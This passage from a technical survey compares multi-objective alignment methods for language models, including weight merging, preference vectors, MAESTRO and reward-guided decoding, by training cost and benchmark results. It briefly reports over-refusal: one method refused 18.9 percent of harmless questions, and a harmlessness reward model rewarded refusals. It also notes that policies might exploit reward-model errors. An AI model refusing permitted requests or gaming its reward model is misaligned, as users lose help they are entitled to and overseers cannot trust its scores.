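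MODPO still needs one training run per setting. Saving about 70 percent per run lets a developer serve roughly three and a half times as many settings on the same budget, but adding a third objective multiplies the number of weight vectors by six. MODPO also doesn't reduce the cost of annotation. With $M$ objectives, it needs comparisons for one objective and reward models for the other $M - 1$, although developers can train the reward models once and reuse them for every setting.

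MORLHF and MODPO, like most of the methods below, assume that a user's preferences add up to a weighted sum. A father who will accept any style as long as the answer fits on one page is setting a limit, which a weighted sum doesn't express. Zhou et al. and Rame et al. both acknowledge that real preferences may not add up this way.

### Merging one expert per objective

Rame and colleagues reduced the number of runs from $N$ to $M$ with Rewarded Soups. They start from one fine-tuned model, train a copy on each reward separately and average the copies' weights, number by number, in the proportions the user wants:

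$$\theta(w) = w_1\theta_1 + \dots + w_M\theta_M$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for all the weights of expert $i$. The result is an ordinary policy that needs one forward pass per token.

Averaging the experts' weights produces roughly the average of their outputs because the experts all start from the same model and fine-tuning moves them only a short way from it. A neural network's output doesn't depend linearly on its weights, but most smooth functions are nearly linear over short distances. Averaging two networks trained separately from scratch usually produces a bad one. Rame and colleagues tested this explanation in image captioning. Averaging the experts' predictions gave somewhat better results than averaging their weights, but it required running both networks.

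The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that a merged model scores at least as well on each reward as the average of the experts' scores. If one expert scores 4 on helpfulness and another scores 2, an equal merge should score at least 3. The second is that merging can reach the whole Pareto front, the set of trade-offs in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. The researchers proved that both assumptions hold approximately in a simplified case where the rewards are quadratic functions of the weights and curve along the same axes. The evidence that they hold for real language models is experimental.

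The main language experiments used LLaMA-7B with adapters and two reward models per task. On news summaries and Reddit posts, two experts and their merges produced a front with nearly the same shape as the front from a series of MORLHF runs. The area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better, was slightly smaller for MORLHF on news (0.340, against 0.367 for merging) and slightly smaller for merging on Reddit (1.176, against 1.186 for MORLHF).

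Personalized Soups, the method of Jang and colleagues, merges policies in the same way to combine traits. This saves little with their three dimensions, but ten dimensions would need 20 expert policies instead of 1,024 separate ones, if merging ten experts at a time still works.

Merging also moves some of the work from training to serving. Each weight vector in use needs its own merged model in memory, so a thousand users, each with a different weight vector, would require a thousand merged models, or repeated merging as requests arrive, even though the developer trained only $M$ experts.

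### Where averaging fails

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show with a small example how averaging can miss the best trade-off. Imagine a model with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, and two rewards:

$$r_1 = -(a-1)^2 - (b-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(a-3)^2 - 4(b+1)^2$$

The best model for the first reward is $(1, 1)$ and the best for the second is $(3, -1)$. For a user who cares equally about both, merging gives the midpoint, $(2, 0)$, with an average reward of −3.5. The best model for this user is $(2, -0.6)$, with an average reward of −2.6. The second reward is four times as sensitive to $b$, so the best compromise has a value of $b$ closer to that of the second model. Merging misses this compromise because it doesn't account for how steeply each reward falls away from its peak.

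Their remedy is to train every expert on a mixture of all the rewards. In the example, one expert trains on 60 percent of the first reward and 40 percent of the second, and the other on the reverse. The midpoint between these two experts is about $(2, -0.58)$, and its average reward is less than 0.001 below the best possible. Each expert is already a compromise between the two rewards, so the experts are closer together before they are merged.

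The merging proportions have to account for the mixtures. Let $c$ be the share of each expert's own main reward, and divide the rest equally among the other rewards. The columns of a matrix $B$ hold these shares, and the merging coefficients are

$$\lambda = B^{-1} w$$

With two objectives and $c = 0.6$, a user with weights (0.6, 0.4) gets the first expert unchanged. A user with weights (1, 0), who cares only about the first objective, gets coefficients of 3 and −2. These extrapolate well beyond both experts, which magnifies any accidental difference between them. With $c = 0.8$, the same user's coefficients would be 1.33 and −0.33, which are much safer.

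This probably explains why the front collapsed for some values of $c$ when Lee and colleagues tested the method. The problem was especially clear at 0.6, one of the values that the original paper considered. Xie, Zhang and colleagues choose among 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 by training with each for 20 percent of the usual steps, which could increase training compute by up to 60 percent.

With a suitable $c$, the mixed experts merge better. The usual measure of a front is its hypervolume, the area or volume of reward combinations that the front matches or beats, counted from a fixed poor reference point. On helpfulness against harmlessness with Llama 2 7B, Bone Soups had a hypervolume of 1.24 and Rewarded Soups had 1.06. Lee and colleagues, who used other data and their own settings, also found that Bone Soups had the higher hypervolume, 9.48 against 8.79. Hypervolumes from different tasks are on different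 scales, so we can compare these figures only within each pair.

The gap between merging and direct training became visible with three objectives. In a question-answering test with T5-large, an older and smaller model, MORLHF policies beat the Rewarded Soups front, and Bone Soups beat both. The researchers suggest their method should work with more than three objectives, but they didn't test this.

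### Adding parameter differences

A related method adds changes to a base model instead of averaging whole experts. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train two copies of a model for each preference. One copy learns from the original comparisons. The other learns from the same comparisons with the labels swapped, so it becomes deliberately unhelpful, for instance. The difference between their weights is the preference vector:

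$$\phi_i = \theta_i^{+} - \theta_i^{-}, \qquad \theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_1\phi_1 + \dots + \eta_M\phi_M$$

Each $\eta_i$ sets the strength of one preference. The values don't have to sum to one, and a negative value reverses the preference, so a single vector could make answers longer or shorter. Computing a new combination takes seconds and doesn't require a GPU.

Training the second copy for the opposite preference changes the weights in a direction that is only partly opposite, so the second copy isn't redundant. The cosine similarity between the two changes, which would be −1 for exact opposites, ranged from −0.47 to −0.71 across three models. Without the second copy, the harmlessness score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 3.25 to 1.27 and its helpfulness score from 2.00 to 1.45.

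On eight H100 processors, training all four copies for two preferences took 4 hours, while Rewarded Soups took 31 hours. Most of the difference in time comes from replacing PPO with DPO. Two other DPO methods that trained a single policy took one hour each, which matches about an hour for each of the four copies. Subtraction doubles the number of runs because it needs two copies per preference. The method doesn't need a reward model to train the policies, but it still needs comparisons for every preference.

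The policies that took less compute to train were better in only some respects. In a small human evaluation, the preference-vector model's responses won 77.5 percent of comparisons on helpfulness, against 38.4 percent for Rewarded Soups. Rewarded Soups did better on harmlessness, winning 58.6 percent against 52.2 percent. But it also refused 18.9 percent of harmless factual questions, compared with 10.1 percent for preference vectors, so some of its apparent safety was excessive caution.

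Liang and colleagues then added two more preferences, psychological support and honesty, to the 3-billion-weight model. All four scores stayed above those of the base model, but the preferences interfered with one another:

| Vectors added to the base model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Support | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
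| The same two and support | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

Adding the support vector made the model less honest than it had been with no vectors. The honesty vector more than reversed that loss, but helpfulness and harmlessness ended more than a quarter below their earlier values. Four preferences are too few to predict the effect of ten, but the losses suggest that developers can't keep adding vectors without adjusting their strengths. The researchers set every strength to 1 and describe how best to choose the strengths as an open problem.

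The method also seems to depend on DPO. Across training runs with different random seeds, the DPO-based vectors were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.999. With PPO, the similarity was only 0.26 for helpfulness and 0.21 for harmlessness. The two PPO-trained copies of each model were fairly consistent across seeds, but subtracting one from the other to get the vector apparently left a lot of noise.

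### One policy that reads the weights

In the third design, the policy learns during training to respond to different preference weights. This design needs no merging, and users with different weights can share one copy of the model. Methods differ mainly in how they give the weights to the policy.

Rewards-in-Context uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses. Reward models first score a large set of responses on every objective. The model then learns to produce each response from a prompt that includes that response's scores. At generation time, the system converts the user's weights into target scores, such as a high score for humor and a moderate one for helpfulness, and puts them in the prompt. This method avoids reinforcement learning but requires knowing the range of every reward. Directional preference alignment (DPA) also controls the output by changing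 only the prompt.

Panacea puts the user's preference weights inside the model. Its adapters have a short list of scaling factors in every layer, and the preference weights serve as some of these factors. MO-ODPO and MOC (2026) instead write the preference weights into the prompt as text or special tokens. MO-ODPO trains with DPO on responses that the policy generates during training.

All of these methods require choosing which weight vectors to train the policy on. Most draw them from a fixed distribution, but Lee and colleagues argue that no fixed distribution works for every pair of objectives. They drew weight vectors from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter $\alpha_i$ per objective. Large parameters concentrate the draws near equal weights, while values below 1 push them toward the extremes, where one objective has nearly all the weight. Drawing near equal weights worked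 well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humor and helpfulness, it produced almost no range of behavior, while drawing near the extremes restored that range.

Training for the average user can also make results worse for a minority. Suppose 10 percent of the weight vectors are hard to serve. A change that raises reward by one point on the other 90 percent and lowers it by one point on this 10 percent raises the average by 0.8 points, so ordinary training will make that change.

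MAESTRO, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, therefore lets the distribution move during training, toward the weights that the policy serves worst:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

$J_w$ is the average combined reward of the policy when a user asks for weights $w$. In each round of training, the policy first answers eight prompts with weights drawn from the current distribution, and the system estimates how increasing each $\alpha_i$ would change the reward. It then lowers each $\alpha_i$ whose increase would raise the reward and raises the others, within limits that keep the distribution from shrinking to a single point. Next, the policy answers 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution and is trained on the results with PPO. Each prompt begins with the weights in plain words, such as "Be 80% harmless,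 20% helpful", and a description of each objective.

The following table compares MAESTRO with the earlier methods on LLaMA-2-7B. The hours are for training on harmlessness and helpfulness with A100 processors, and the other columns give hypervolumes for three pairs of objectives:

| Method | GPU hours | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
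| MORLHF, 11 runs | 101.94 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |

The hours mostly reflect the number of runs. One MORLHF run takes 9.27 hours, two Rewarded Soups experts take twice that, and MAESTRO's single run takes slightly less than one MORLHF run. MAESTRO's total training time is about a tenth of MORLHF's here because the test used eleven weight vectors. With 101 vectors it would be about a hundredth, and with only one setting the two methods would take almost the same time. Rewards-in-Context and Panacea also train a single policy, but they took longer because they used extra stages or passes through the data.

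MAESTRO has a clear quality advantage on the first two pairs. It also scored highest there at the worst-served weight vector, the measure it was designed to improve. On harmlessness and helpfulness, that score was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for Bone Soups. On summaries, its lead in hypervolume is much smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and three of the four other methods in that comparison scored higher at their worst-served weight vector. The two summary objectives hardly conflict, so there was little for the method to improve. Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO matched or exceeded MORLHF, but they base this on plotted fronts and give no hypervolumes for MORLHF.

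The comparison has other weaknesses. The team had to write its own version of Panacea because it found no runnable code. Its version of MO-ODPO barely responded to the weights, although the original researchers had reported a good range with a larger model and full fine-tuning. Weak results for a competing method may therefore come partly from the setup. Responses were also at most 128 tokens long, so the results may not carry over to an assistant that writes whole pages.

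Most of these scores also come from the reward models used in training, so they would not show whether a policy had exploited those models' errors. When the researchers scored the same responses with different reward models, MAESTRO stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context fell far behind. The check also showed that the original harmlessness model for one dataset rewarded refusals even for innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, and this affected every method. A single policy can follow a user's weights perfectly and still give bad answers if one of the reward models is wrong.

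### What a new objective costs

Suppose a developer already serves two objectives in steps of 0.1 and wants to add humor as a third. The number of weight vectors rises from 11 to 66, but the existing eleven remain valid for users who don't care about humor. Each design then needs the following work:

| Design | New policy runs | Existing policies that remain useful |
|---|---|---|
| MORLHF or MODPO | 55 | 11 |
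| Rewarded Soups | 1 | 2 |
| Bone Soups | 3 | 0 |
| Preference vectors | 2, with DPO | 4 |
| Rewards-in-Context, Panacea or MAESTRO | 1 | 0 |

Adding a third reward, such as humor, to Bone Soups requires retraining every expert, because each one trains on a mix of all the rewards. A single shared policy also needs retraining, which might take no longer than training one new expert for Rewarded Soups. But retraining can change the answers given to users who never asked for humor, so the developer would have to test all the old settings again.

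All of these designs need information about what people find funny. Most require a reward model for humor, but preference vectors need only comparisons, as does MODPO if humor is the one objective it learns directly.

MAESTRO is a partial exception. Lee and colleagues took a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only its prompt to ask for humor and helpfulness. The range of its responses was four to five times as wide as the untrained base model's with the same prompts. This suggests that the policy had learned something general about following stated weights, although only humor was new, since both pairs included helpfulness.

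A single run may also become less effective as the number of objectives grows. An expert trains on its own objective with a weight of 1, while a shared policy trains on each of $M$ objectives with an average weight of $1/M$. To the extent that the shared policy ignores the weights in its prompt, an unchanged penalty for leaving the reference policy is effectively $M$ times as strong. Lee and colleagues got better fronts when they divided the penalty by $M$, but they also let the policy move further from the reference in those runs, so the smaller penalty may not explain the whole gain.

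Their tests stop at three objectives, where 66 weight vectors would cover every possible weighting in steps of 0.1. Merging has been tested with slightly more objectives. Rame and colleagues averaged four experts for a language assistant and five for image captioning, and Liang and colleagues combined four preference vectors. But these larger tests weighted every objective equally, so they don't show whether merging can serve people who weight four or five objectives very differently.

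## Decoding guided by a reward model

Guided decoding doesn't require the policy training runs described in the previous section, but developers still have to train the guide model and run it throughout every response.

### From whole responses to single tokens

The best policy, $\pi^*$, multiplies the reference policy's probability for each complete response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Guided decoding uses the unchanged model as the reference policy and requires a version of this formula for single tokens.

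Let $s$ be the prompt plus the text so far, and let $v$ be a possible next token. The probability that the best policy writes $v$ is the combined probability of all complete responses that continue $s$ with $v$. Adding up the formula over those responses gives

$$\pi^*(v \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \mid s, v\big]}{\sum_{v'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(v' \mid s)\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \mid s, v'\big]}$$

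The expectation is an average over the ways the unchanged policy might finish the response. The troublesome $Z(x)$ cancels out. The sum that remains runs over the vocabulary, which has 32,000 tokens in Llama 2, instead of over every possible response. If we write $V(s,v)$ for $\beta$ times the logarithm of the expectation, the rule becomes

$$\pi^*(v \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)\; e^{\,V(s,v)/\beta}$$

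$V$ measures the reward we can expect in the future if the model writes $v$ now. Suppose the answer to "How do vaccines work?" has so far reached the word "Vaccines", and only three tokens can follow. With $\beta = 0.5$, the rule gives:

| Next token | Unchanged policy | $V$ for the father | Guided, father | $V$ for the doctor | Guided, doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| teach | 20% | 1.0 | 53% | 0 | 4% |
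| elicit | 50% | 0 | 18% | 1.0 | 78% |
| contain | 30% | 0.5 | 29% | 0.5 | 17% |

For the father, the three multipliers are $e^2 = 7.4$, $e^0 = 1$ and $e^1 = 2.7$. Multiplying by the original probabilities gives 1.48, 0.50 and 0.82, and dividing each product by their sum, 2.79, gives the new probabilities. The doctor gets a different answer from the same policy because the guide supplies different values of $V$.

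$V$ can be higher than the average future reward. If half of the likely endings score 2 and half score 0, the average is 1, which would give a multiplier of 7.4. The exact multiplier is the average of $e^4$ and $e^0$, about 27.8, which corresponds to a $V$ of 1.66. The exact rule favors tokens that keep a very good ending within reach, since guidance will continue to steer the model toward that ending. A simpler rule uses the average reward instead.

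### Scoring an unfinished answer

Nobody can compute $V$ exactly, because it depends on every possible ending. An ordinary reward model doesn't provide it either, because it was trained on comparisons of complete responses, not of fragments such as "Vaccines elicit an immune response, which just means that". This fragment may begin a very simple explanation, but a reward model could give it a low score for its technical words or for breaking off in the middle.

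*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) scores the fragments with an ordinary reward model anyway. At each step, it takes the policy's $k$ most likely tokens, appends each one to the text so far, and scores the results with the reward model. It then adds each token's reward, multiplied by a strength setting, to the policy's score for that token and picks the token with the highest total. Each new token therefore requires one pass of the policy and $k$ passes of the reward model.

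With $k = 10$ and OPT-2.7B as the policy, generation took 1.9 times as long as ordinary decoding and raised the average reward by 6.8 percent. The models in this early result are very small by current standards. The reward models used with the OPT policies had only 125 or 350 million weights, so running one ten times processes 1.25 to 3.5 billion weights, compared with 2.7 billion for the policy's pass. Based on weight counts alone, generation should take 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as ordinary decoding. Considering 40 candidates instead of ten made little difference to quality, so a developer can keep $k$ small.

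Khanov and colleagues also compared ARGS with trained policies, using OPT-1.3B. ARGS had an average reward of 5.98, against 5.88 for PPO and 5.65 for DPO, but the reward model that scored the responses had also guided ARGS's decoding. ARGS did much worse in *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024), where GPT-4 compared responses from a 7-billion-weight policy and DPO beat ARGS on 71 percent of prompts. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues also found that ARGS often produced gibberish as responses got longer, as we would expect if its scores for fragments are unreliable.

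Another approach is to finish the response before scoring it. Transfer-Q samples ten candidate tokens and scores a continuation of each. To save time, it limits each continuation to 20 tokens, so the reward model usually still scores an incomplete answer. Even so, each output token requires about 200 tokens of trial text.

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) instead uses a separate value function, called a prefix scorer, which is trained to predict from a fragment the reward that the finished response will receive. This addresses the fragment problem without writing trial endings at generation time, but developers must train the extra model.

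### Reward models that score tokens

GenARM, the method of Xu and colleagues, changes the reward model itself. Its guide has the form of a language model, and the reward for a response is the sum of the guide's log-probabilities for its tokens:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training uses ordinary comparisons and raises this sum for the preferred response relative to the other one. The guide then gives every possible next token a score in one pass. At generation time, the method multiplies the two models' probabilities:

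$$\pi(v \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)\; \pi_r(v \mid s)^{1/\beta}$$

Xu and colleagues proved that a guide of this form can represent the preferences of any ordinary reward model. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training on a limited set of comparisons will produce that guide. The token rule is also an approximation, because it rescales the probabilities after every token, while the formula for complete responses rescales them only once.

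The team tested several methods with a 7-billion-weight policy and a guide of the same size. The last column counts wins against DPO plus half of the ties, as judged by GPT-4 on 300 prompts:

| Method | Signal for an unfinished answer | Seconds for 128 tokens | Score against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | Ordinary reward model applied to fragments | 7.74 | 26.9% |
| Transfer-Q | Reward after 20 trial tokens | 130.53 | 33.7% |
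| CARDS | Reward for repeated short segments | 87.09 | 41.9% |
| GenARM | Token-level reward model | 7.28 | 51.4% |

GenARM was about 18 times as fast as Transfer-Q and the only method that matched DPO. ARGS was almost as fast as GenARM even though it scores several candidates per token, probably because a graphics processor can score them together and has spare capacity when it serves only one user. A busy server would have less spare capacity.

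In this test, GenARM's guide and the DPO policy were trained as adapters on the same 7-billion-weight model, with one pass through the same comparisons. GenARM therefore saved little or no training compared with DPO, and it needed an additional model at every step of generation. DPO is the better choice when there is a single preference and the guide is as large as the policy.

Guidance adds proportionally less computation when the guide is much smaller than the policy. Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-weight guide with a 70-billion-weight policy. The guide has a tenth as many weights, so it adds roughly 10 percent to the computation per token. Guidance closed more than 70 percent of the quality gap between the unchanged policy and a version fine-tuned with DPO, without training the large model.

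A guide can also serve many preference settings. With one guide per objective, a user's weights become exponents:

$$\pi(v \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)\; \prod_{i=1}^{M} \pi_{r,i}(v \mid s)^{\,w_i/\beta}$$

Changing the objectives' weights requires no training, so the number of training runs grows with the number of objectives, $M$, rather than the number of settings, $N$. On helpfulness and harmlessness, GenARM's front was better than that of Rewarded Soups and comparable to that of policies trained separately for each setting. However, GenARM has to run the policy and all $M$ guides for every token, while Rewarded Soups merges its experts into one policy before generation.

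### How PAD handles a new preference

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, use one guide for all preferences. Their method, whose name stands for personalized alignment at decoding-time, writes the reward for adding token $v$ under preference $p$ as

$$R(p, s, v) = w_p^{\top} \phi(s, v)$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of features of the text, and $w_p$ contains a weight for how desirable each feature is. PAD uses the same structure as the personalized reward models built from shared components, but applies it to individual tokens. Part of the guide takes a description of the preference, such as "expert and comprehensive", and outputs the weights.

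To choose a token, the guide needs the total future reward and not just the reward for the next token. If the policy's way of continuing stays fixed, the weights are the same at every future step, so they can be taken outside the average:

$$Q(p, s, v) = w_p^{\top}\, \psi(s, v)$$

$\psi$, called the successor features, is the expected total of each feature over the rest of the response. For example, suppose responses continuing with "teach" have an average total of 4 for simplicity and 2 for detail, while those continuing with "elicit" have 1 and 3. For the father, who weights simplicity and detail equally, "teach" is worth 3 and "elicit" is worth 2. For a reader who cares only about detail, "teach" is worth 2 and "elicit" is worth 3. The feature totals are the same for both readers, so a new preference changes only the weights.

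This is exact only while the policy continues in the same way. A guide that favors detail will lead the policy to different endings, which have different totals. Chen and colleagues therefore give a bound on the reward lost with an unseen preference, $w_{\text{new}}$, by a guide that knows the optimal values for preferences $w_1$ to $w_n$:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; T\, \phi_{\max}\, \min_j \lVert w_{\text{new}} - w_j \rVert$$

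Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the feature vector, and the last term is the distance to the nearest known preference. For a response of 128 tokens with $\phi_{\max} = 1$ and weight vectors of length 1, the total reward is at most 128. At a distance of 0.1, the bound limits the loss to 12.8.

The correct limit appears to be twice as large. Changing the weights by this distance can change the total reward of any response by up to 12.8. The response that was best under the old weights can therefore lose 12.8 while another gains 12.8, which leaves a gap of 25.6. The proof compares the old and new rewards on the same text, so it doesn't cover this case. In either form, the bound supports the reasonable idea that PAD should do well on preferences close to those it has learned, but it gives no useful guarantee for distant ones. It also assumes that the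 features can express the new preference, which they may not if, for example, a user wants every explanation told as a bedtime story.

### PAD's algorithm and its costs

PAD's guide trains in two stages. In the first, training sets all the preference weights to 1 and adjusts the guide to learn general features from comparisons. In the second, it freezes the features and learns to turn descriptions of preferences into weights. Generation then repeats four steps for each token:

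1. The policy computes its next-token probabilities, $\pi(v \mid s)$.
2. The method keeps the ten most likely tokens.
3. The guide computes $\log(\hat\pi_\theta / \hat\pi_0)$ for each of them, where $\hat\pi_\theta$ is the output of the trained guide and $\hat\pi_0$ is that of the same model before training.
4. The method multiplies these features by the weights $w_p$ and a strength setting, adds $\log \pi(v \mid s)$ and picks the token with the highest total.

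The guide is Llama 3 8B with an adapter trained for three passes through the data on four H100 processors. The data included 160,000 examples for helpfulness, harmlessness, humor and their combinations, prepared with the scoring procedure of Rewards-in-Context. Another 35,000 examples came from HelpSteer2 and 30,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Chen and colleagues describe PAD as requiring no additional training, but this is true only of the policy. The method avoids training a policy for each preference, though it still requires annotation and training a reward model.

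It also moves computation to inference. On one H100, a test that took 120 seconds with ordinary decoding took 256 seconds with PAD, or 358 seconds when PAD sampled from the ten candidates instead of always taking the best one. Generating ten complete responses and choosing among them took 1,250 seconds. PAD raised memory use from 16,950 to 34,045 megabytes, an increase of about what a second 8-billion-weight model needs at two bytes per weight.

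The same guide improved several other policies without retraining, including Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. This saves training for developers who often replace their policy. But an 8-billion-weight guide is four times as large as a 2-billion-weight policy, so by weight count each token would take about five times as much computation as with the policy alone.

### PAD compared with training and prompting

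Chen and colleagues compared PAD with trained policies and with preference prompting, in which the prompt simply states the preference. The following results are for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor together. "Reward" is the average score from three reward models, and "wins" is how often GPT-4 preferred the response to one from the unchanged policy:

| Method | Reward, Personalized Soups prompts | Wins | Reward, HelpSteer2 prompts | Wins |
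|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged policy | 0.32 | n/a | 0.17 | n/a |
| MORLHF | 0.68 | 33% | 0.43 | 58% |
| MODPO | 0.25 | 68% | 0.10 | 52% |
| Personalized Soups | −0.09 | 81% | 0.09 | 68% |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.63 | 59% | 0.43 | 51% |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.58 | 62% | 0.44 | 59% |
| Preference prompting | 0.18 | 76% | 0.06 | 60% |
| PAD | 0.85 | 78% | 0.70 | 69% |

PAD earns much higher rewards than prompting on both sets of prompts, but when GPT-4 is the judge, it leads by only two points on the first set and nine on the second. When each method pursued one objective at a time, PAD won 84 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 78 and 75 percent for prompting. The reward models scored the prompted responses below those of the unchanged policy, but GPT-4 preferred the prompted responses in 76 percent of cases on the first set and 60 percent on the second.

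Almost all of the difference in reward on the first set comes from humor, where PAD scored 0.75 and prompting −1.28. The test used reward models from Rewards-in-Context, whose scoring procedure also produced most of PAD's training data. PAD probably had an advantage on this measure because its guide was trained to predict similar scores. GPT-4 also preferred PAD on humor, but it rated prompting higher on helpfulness, by 70 to 63 percent on the first set and 51 to 43 percent on the second.

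One example in *PAD* illustrates the problem. The user wanted a helpful, harmless and humorous answer about self-sufficient living spaces. With prompting, the model wrote awkwardly about "humor principles" such as cheerful decorations. PAD gave a sensible list of water, energy and waste systems, but no jokes. It did much better on a humorous internship offer letter, which was full of jokes.

The results for trained policies may also be unreliable, because Chen's team trained most of these baselines itself and MORLHF's training seems to have failed. On the first set, GPT-4 preferred MORLHF's responses 82 percent of the time on humor but only 4 percent of the time on harmlessness. A policy that optimized all three objectives shouldn't be so unbalanced.

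PAD also beat prompting on all eight combinations of three other contrasts: expert or preliminary, informative or concise, and creative or factual. Only the third contrast is clearly new to the guide, although the researchers describe all three as unseen. The guide had been trained on HelpSteer2's ratings for complexity and verbosity, which are close to the first two. The test therefore provides little evidence about preferences that are far from the training data.

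### A small classifier as the guide

An 8-billion-weight guide is expensive to run beside an 8-billion-weight policy. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CLIPer*, replace it with a classifier of only 160 million weights, about 2 percent of the size of the 7-billion-weight policy in their tests. The classifier estimates how well a text fits each of several traits, such as "concise" or "playful". Guidance then follows Bayes' rule, with a strength setting $\alpha$:

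$$\pi(v \mid s, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)\; P(c \mid s, v)^{\alpha}$$

Here $c$ is the trait the user wants. If the classifier gives one token a 90 percent chance of belonging to a playful text and another a 10 percent chance, guidance with $\alpha = 0.8$ multiplies the first token's odds against the second by 5.8. For several traits, the method multiplies their probabilities, which assumes the traits are independent.

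A simple classifier would need a separate pass for every token in the vocabulary. CLIPer's classifier instead outputs a table with one row per token and one column per trait, so a single pass covers all tokens and all traits. Su and colleagues summarize how costs grow with the number of traits, $d$:

| Method | Training cost | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned policy per combination | $2^d$ | Constant |
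| Personalized Soups | $d$ | Constant |
| MoPE, which runs one expert per trait | $d$ | $d$ |
| CLIPer | Constant | Constant |

The entry for CLIPer's training cost counts the one model it trains but not the work of producing training data, which grows with every trait. For each trait, the researchers had the policy write 16 responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model and kept the best one. Six traits therefore require 96,000 responses for every 1,000 prompts. Adding a trait also means retraining the classifier, because its probabilities have to sum to one across the traits.

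Preparing the data probably takes much more computation than training the classifier. A training pass takes roughly three times as much computation as a forward pass. By that estimate, generating 16 responses with a 7-billion-weight policy takes over 200 times as much computation as training the 160-million-weight classifier once on the response that was kept. The method also needs an existing reward model for each trait, so a full accounting includes the comparisons used to train that model. With CLIPer, each additional trait adds little computation at generation time, but the total resources needed for training grow linearly with the number of traits, as they do for Personalized Soups.

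CLIPer had little advantage over prompting. It won 53 percent of comparisons with one trait, 50.5 percent with two and 53.2 percent with three, averaged over two sets of prompts and two automatic judges. Six doctoral students preferred it 65.3 percent of the time, but they rated only 50 questions and one combination of traits. Against fine-tuning on a single trait, CLIPer won 75 percent of comparisons when judged by the reward model that had selected its training data, but only 41 percent when judged by GPT-4o-mini.

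Even CLIPer's small advantage over prompting depended on the strength setting, which the researchers had chosen by comparing the two methods on other data. At strengths of 0.3 or less, prompting got higher reward-model scores on both test sets.

The results at very low strengths suggest that prompting also explains much of CLIPer's success. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the classifier barely affects the text. It would change the relative odds of even the 90 and 10 percent tokens above by only 12 percent. Yet CLIPer at this strength won 51.6 percent of comparisons with prompting in a preliminary test. An almost unguided model shouldn't be able to match a prompted one unless its own prompt also included the preference. If CLIPer's prompt did include it, most of the method's 83 percent win rate over the ordinary policy came from the prompt, not the classifier.

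### Fewer and smaller guide passes

CLIPer saves computation by using a small guide. When a larger guide is necessary, developers can run it less often. The biggest reduction comes from scoring all possible next tokens in one pass, as GenARM does, instead of scoring each candidate separately. The next biggest comes from using a single guide for all objectives.

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, train one token-level reward model that takes the user's weights into account. It is an adapter with a small additional matrix in the middle:

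$$\theta(w) = \theta_0 + c\, B\, W(w)\, A$$

Here $\theta_0$ is one of the guide's frozen weight matrices, $A$ and $B$ are the two thin matrices of a standard adapter, and $c$ is a fixed scale. The small matrix $W(w)$ combines a part shared by all users with a part computed from each user's weights. In the tests, the second part had only 16 numbers for each adapted matrix. During training, the method draws a random weight vector, computes the loss on comparisons for every objective, and adds the losses in those proportions. The guide therefore needs labels for every objective, as GenARM does.

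In Lin and colleagues' measurements, replacing GenARM's three guides, one per objective, with PARM's single guide cut the time to generate 512 tokens on an A40 GPU by about 20 percent, from 48.39 to 38.96 seconds. The policy had 7 billion parameters and each guide had 1.1 billion. Lin and colleagues claim that using one guide in place of $M$ makes inference $M$ times as fast, which would have cut the time by two thirds.

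The policy accounts for most of the generation time, and both methods have to run it. Removing two guides saved 9.43 seconds, or about 4.7 seconds per guide, which implies that the policy alone would take about 34 seconds. On that estimate, GenARM's three guides added 41 percent to the generation time and PARM's single guide added 14 percent. With ten objectives, GenARM would take about 81 seconds and PARM would still take about 39.

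PARM also produced better responses. Its hypervolume with three objectives was 82.12, compared with 44.38 for GenARM. The gap was smaller with two objectives and a larger guide, where PARM scored 113.38, GenARM 99.34, and Rewarded Soups 69.79. Separately trained guides can push toward conflicting tokens, whereas PARM learns the trade-off during training. *UniARM* (2026) continues this work on a unified token-level reward model for several objectives.

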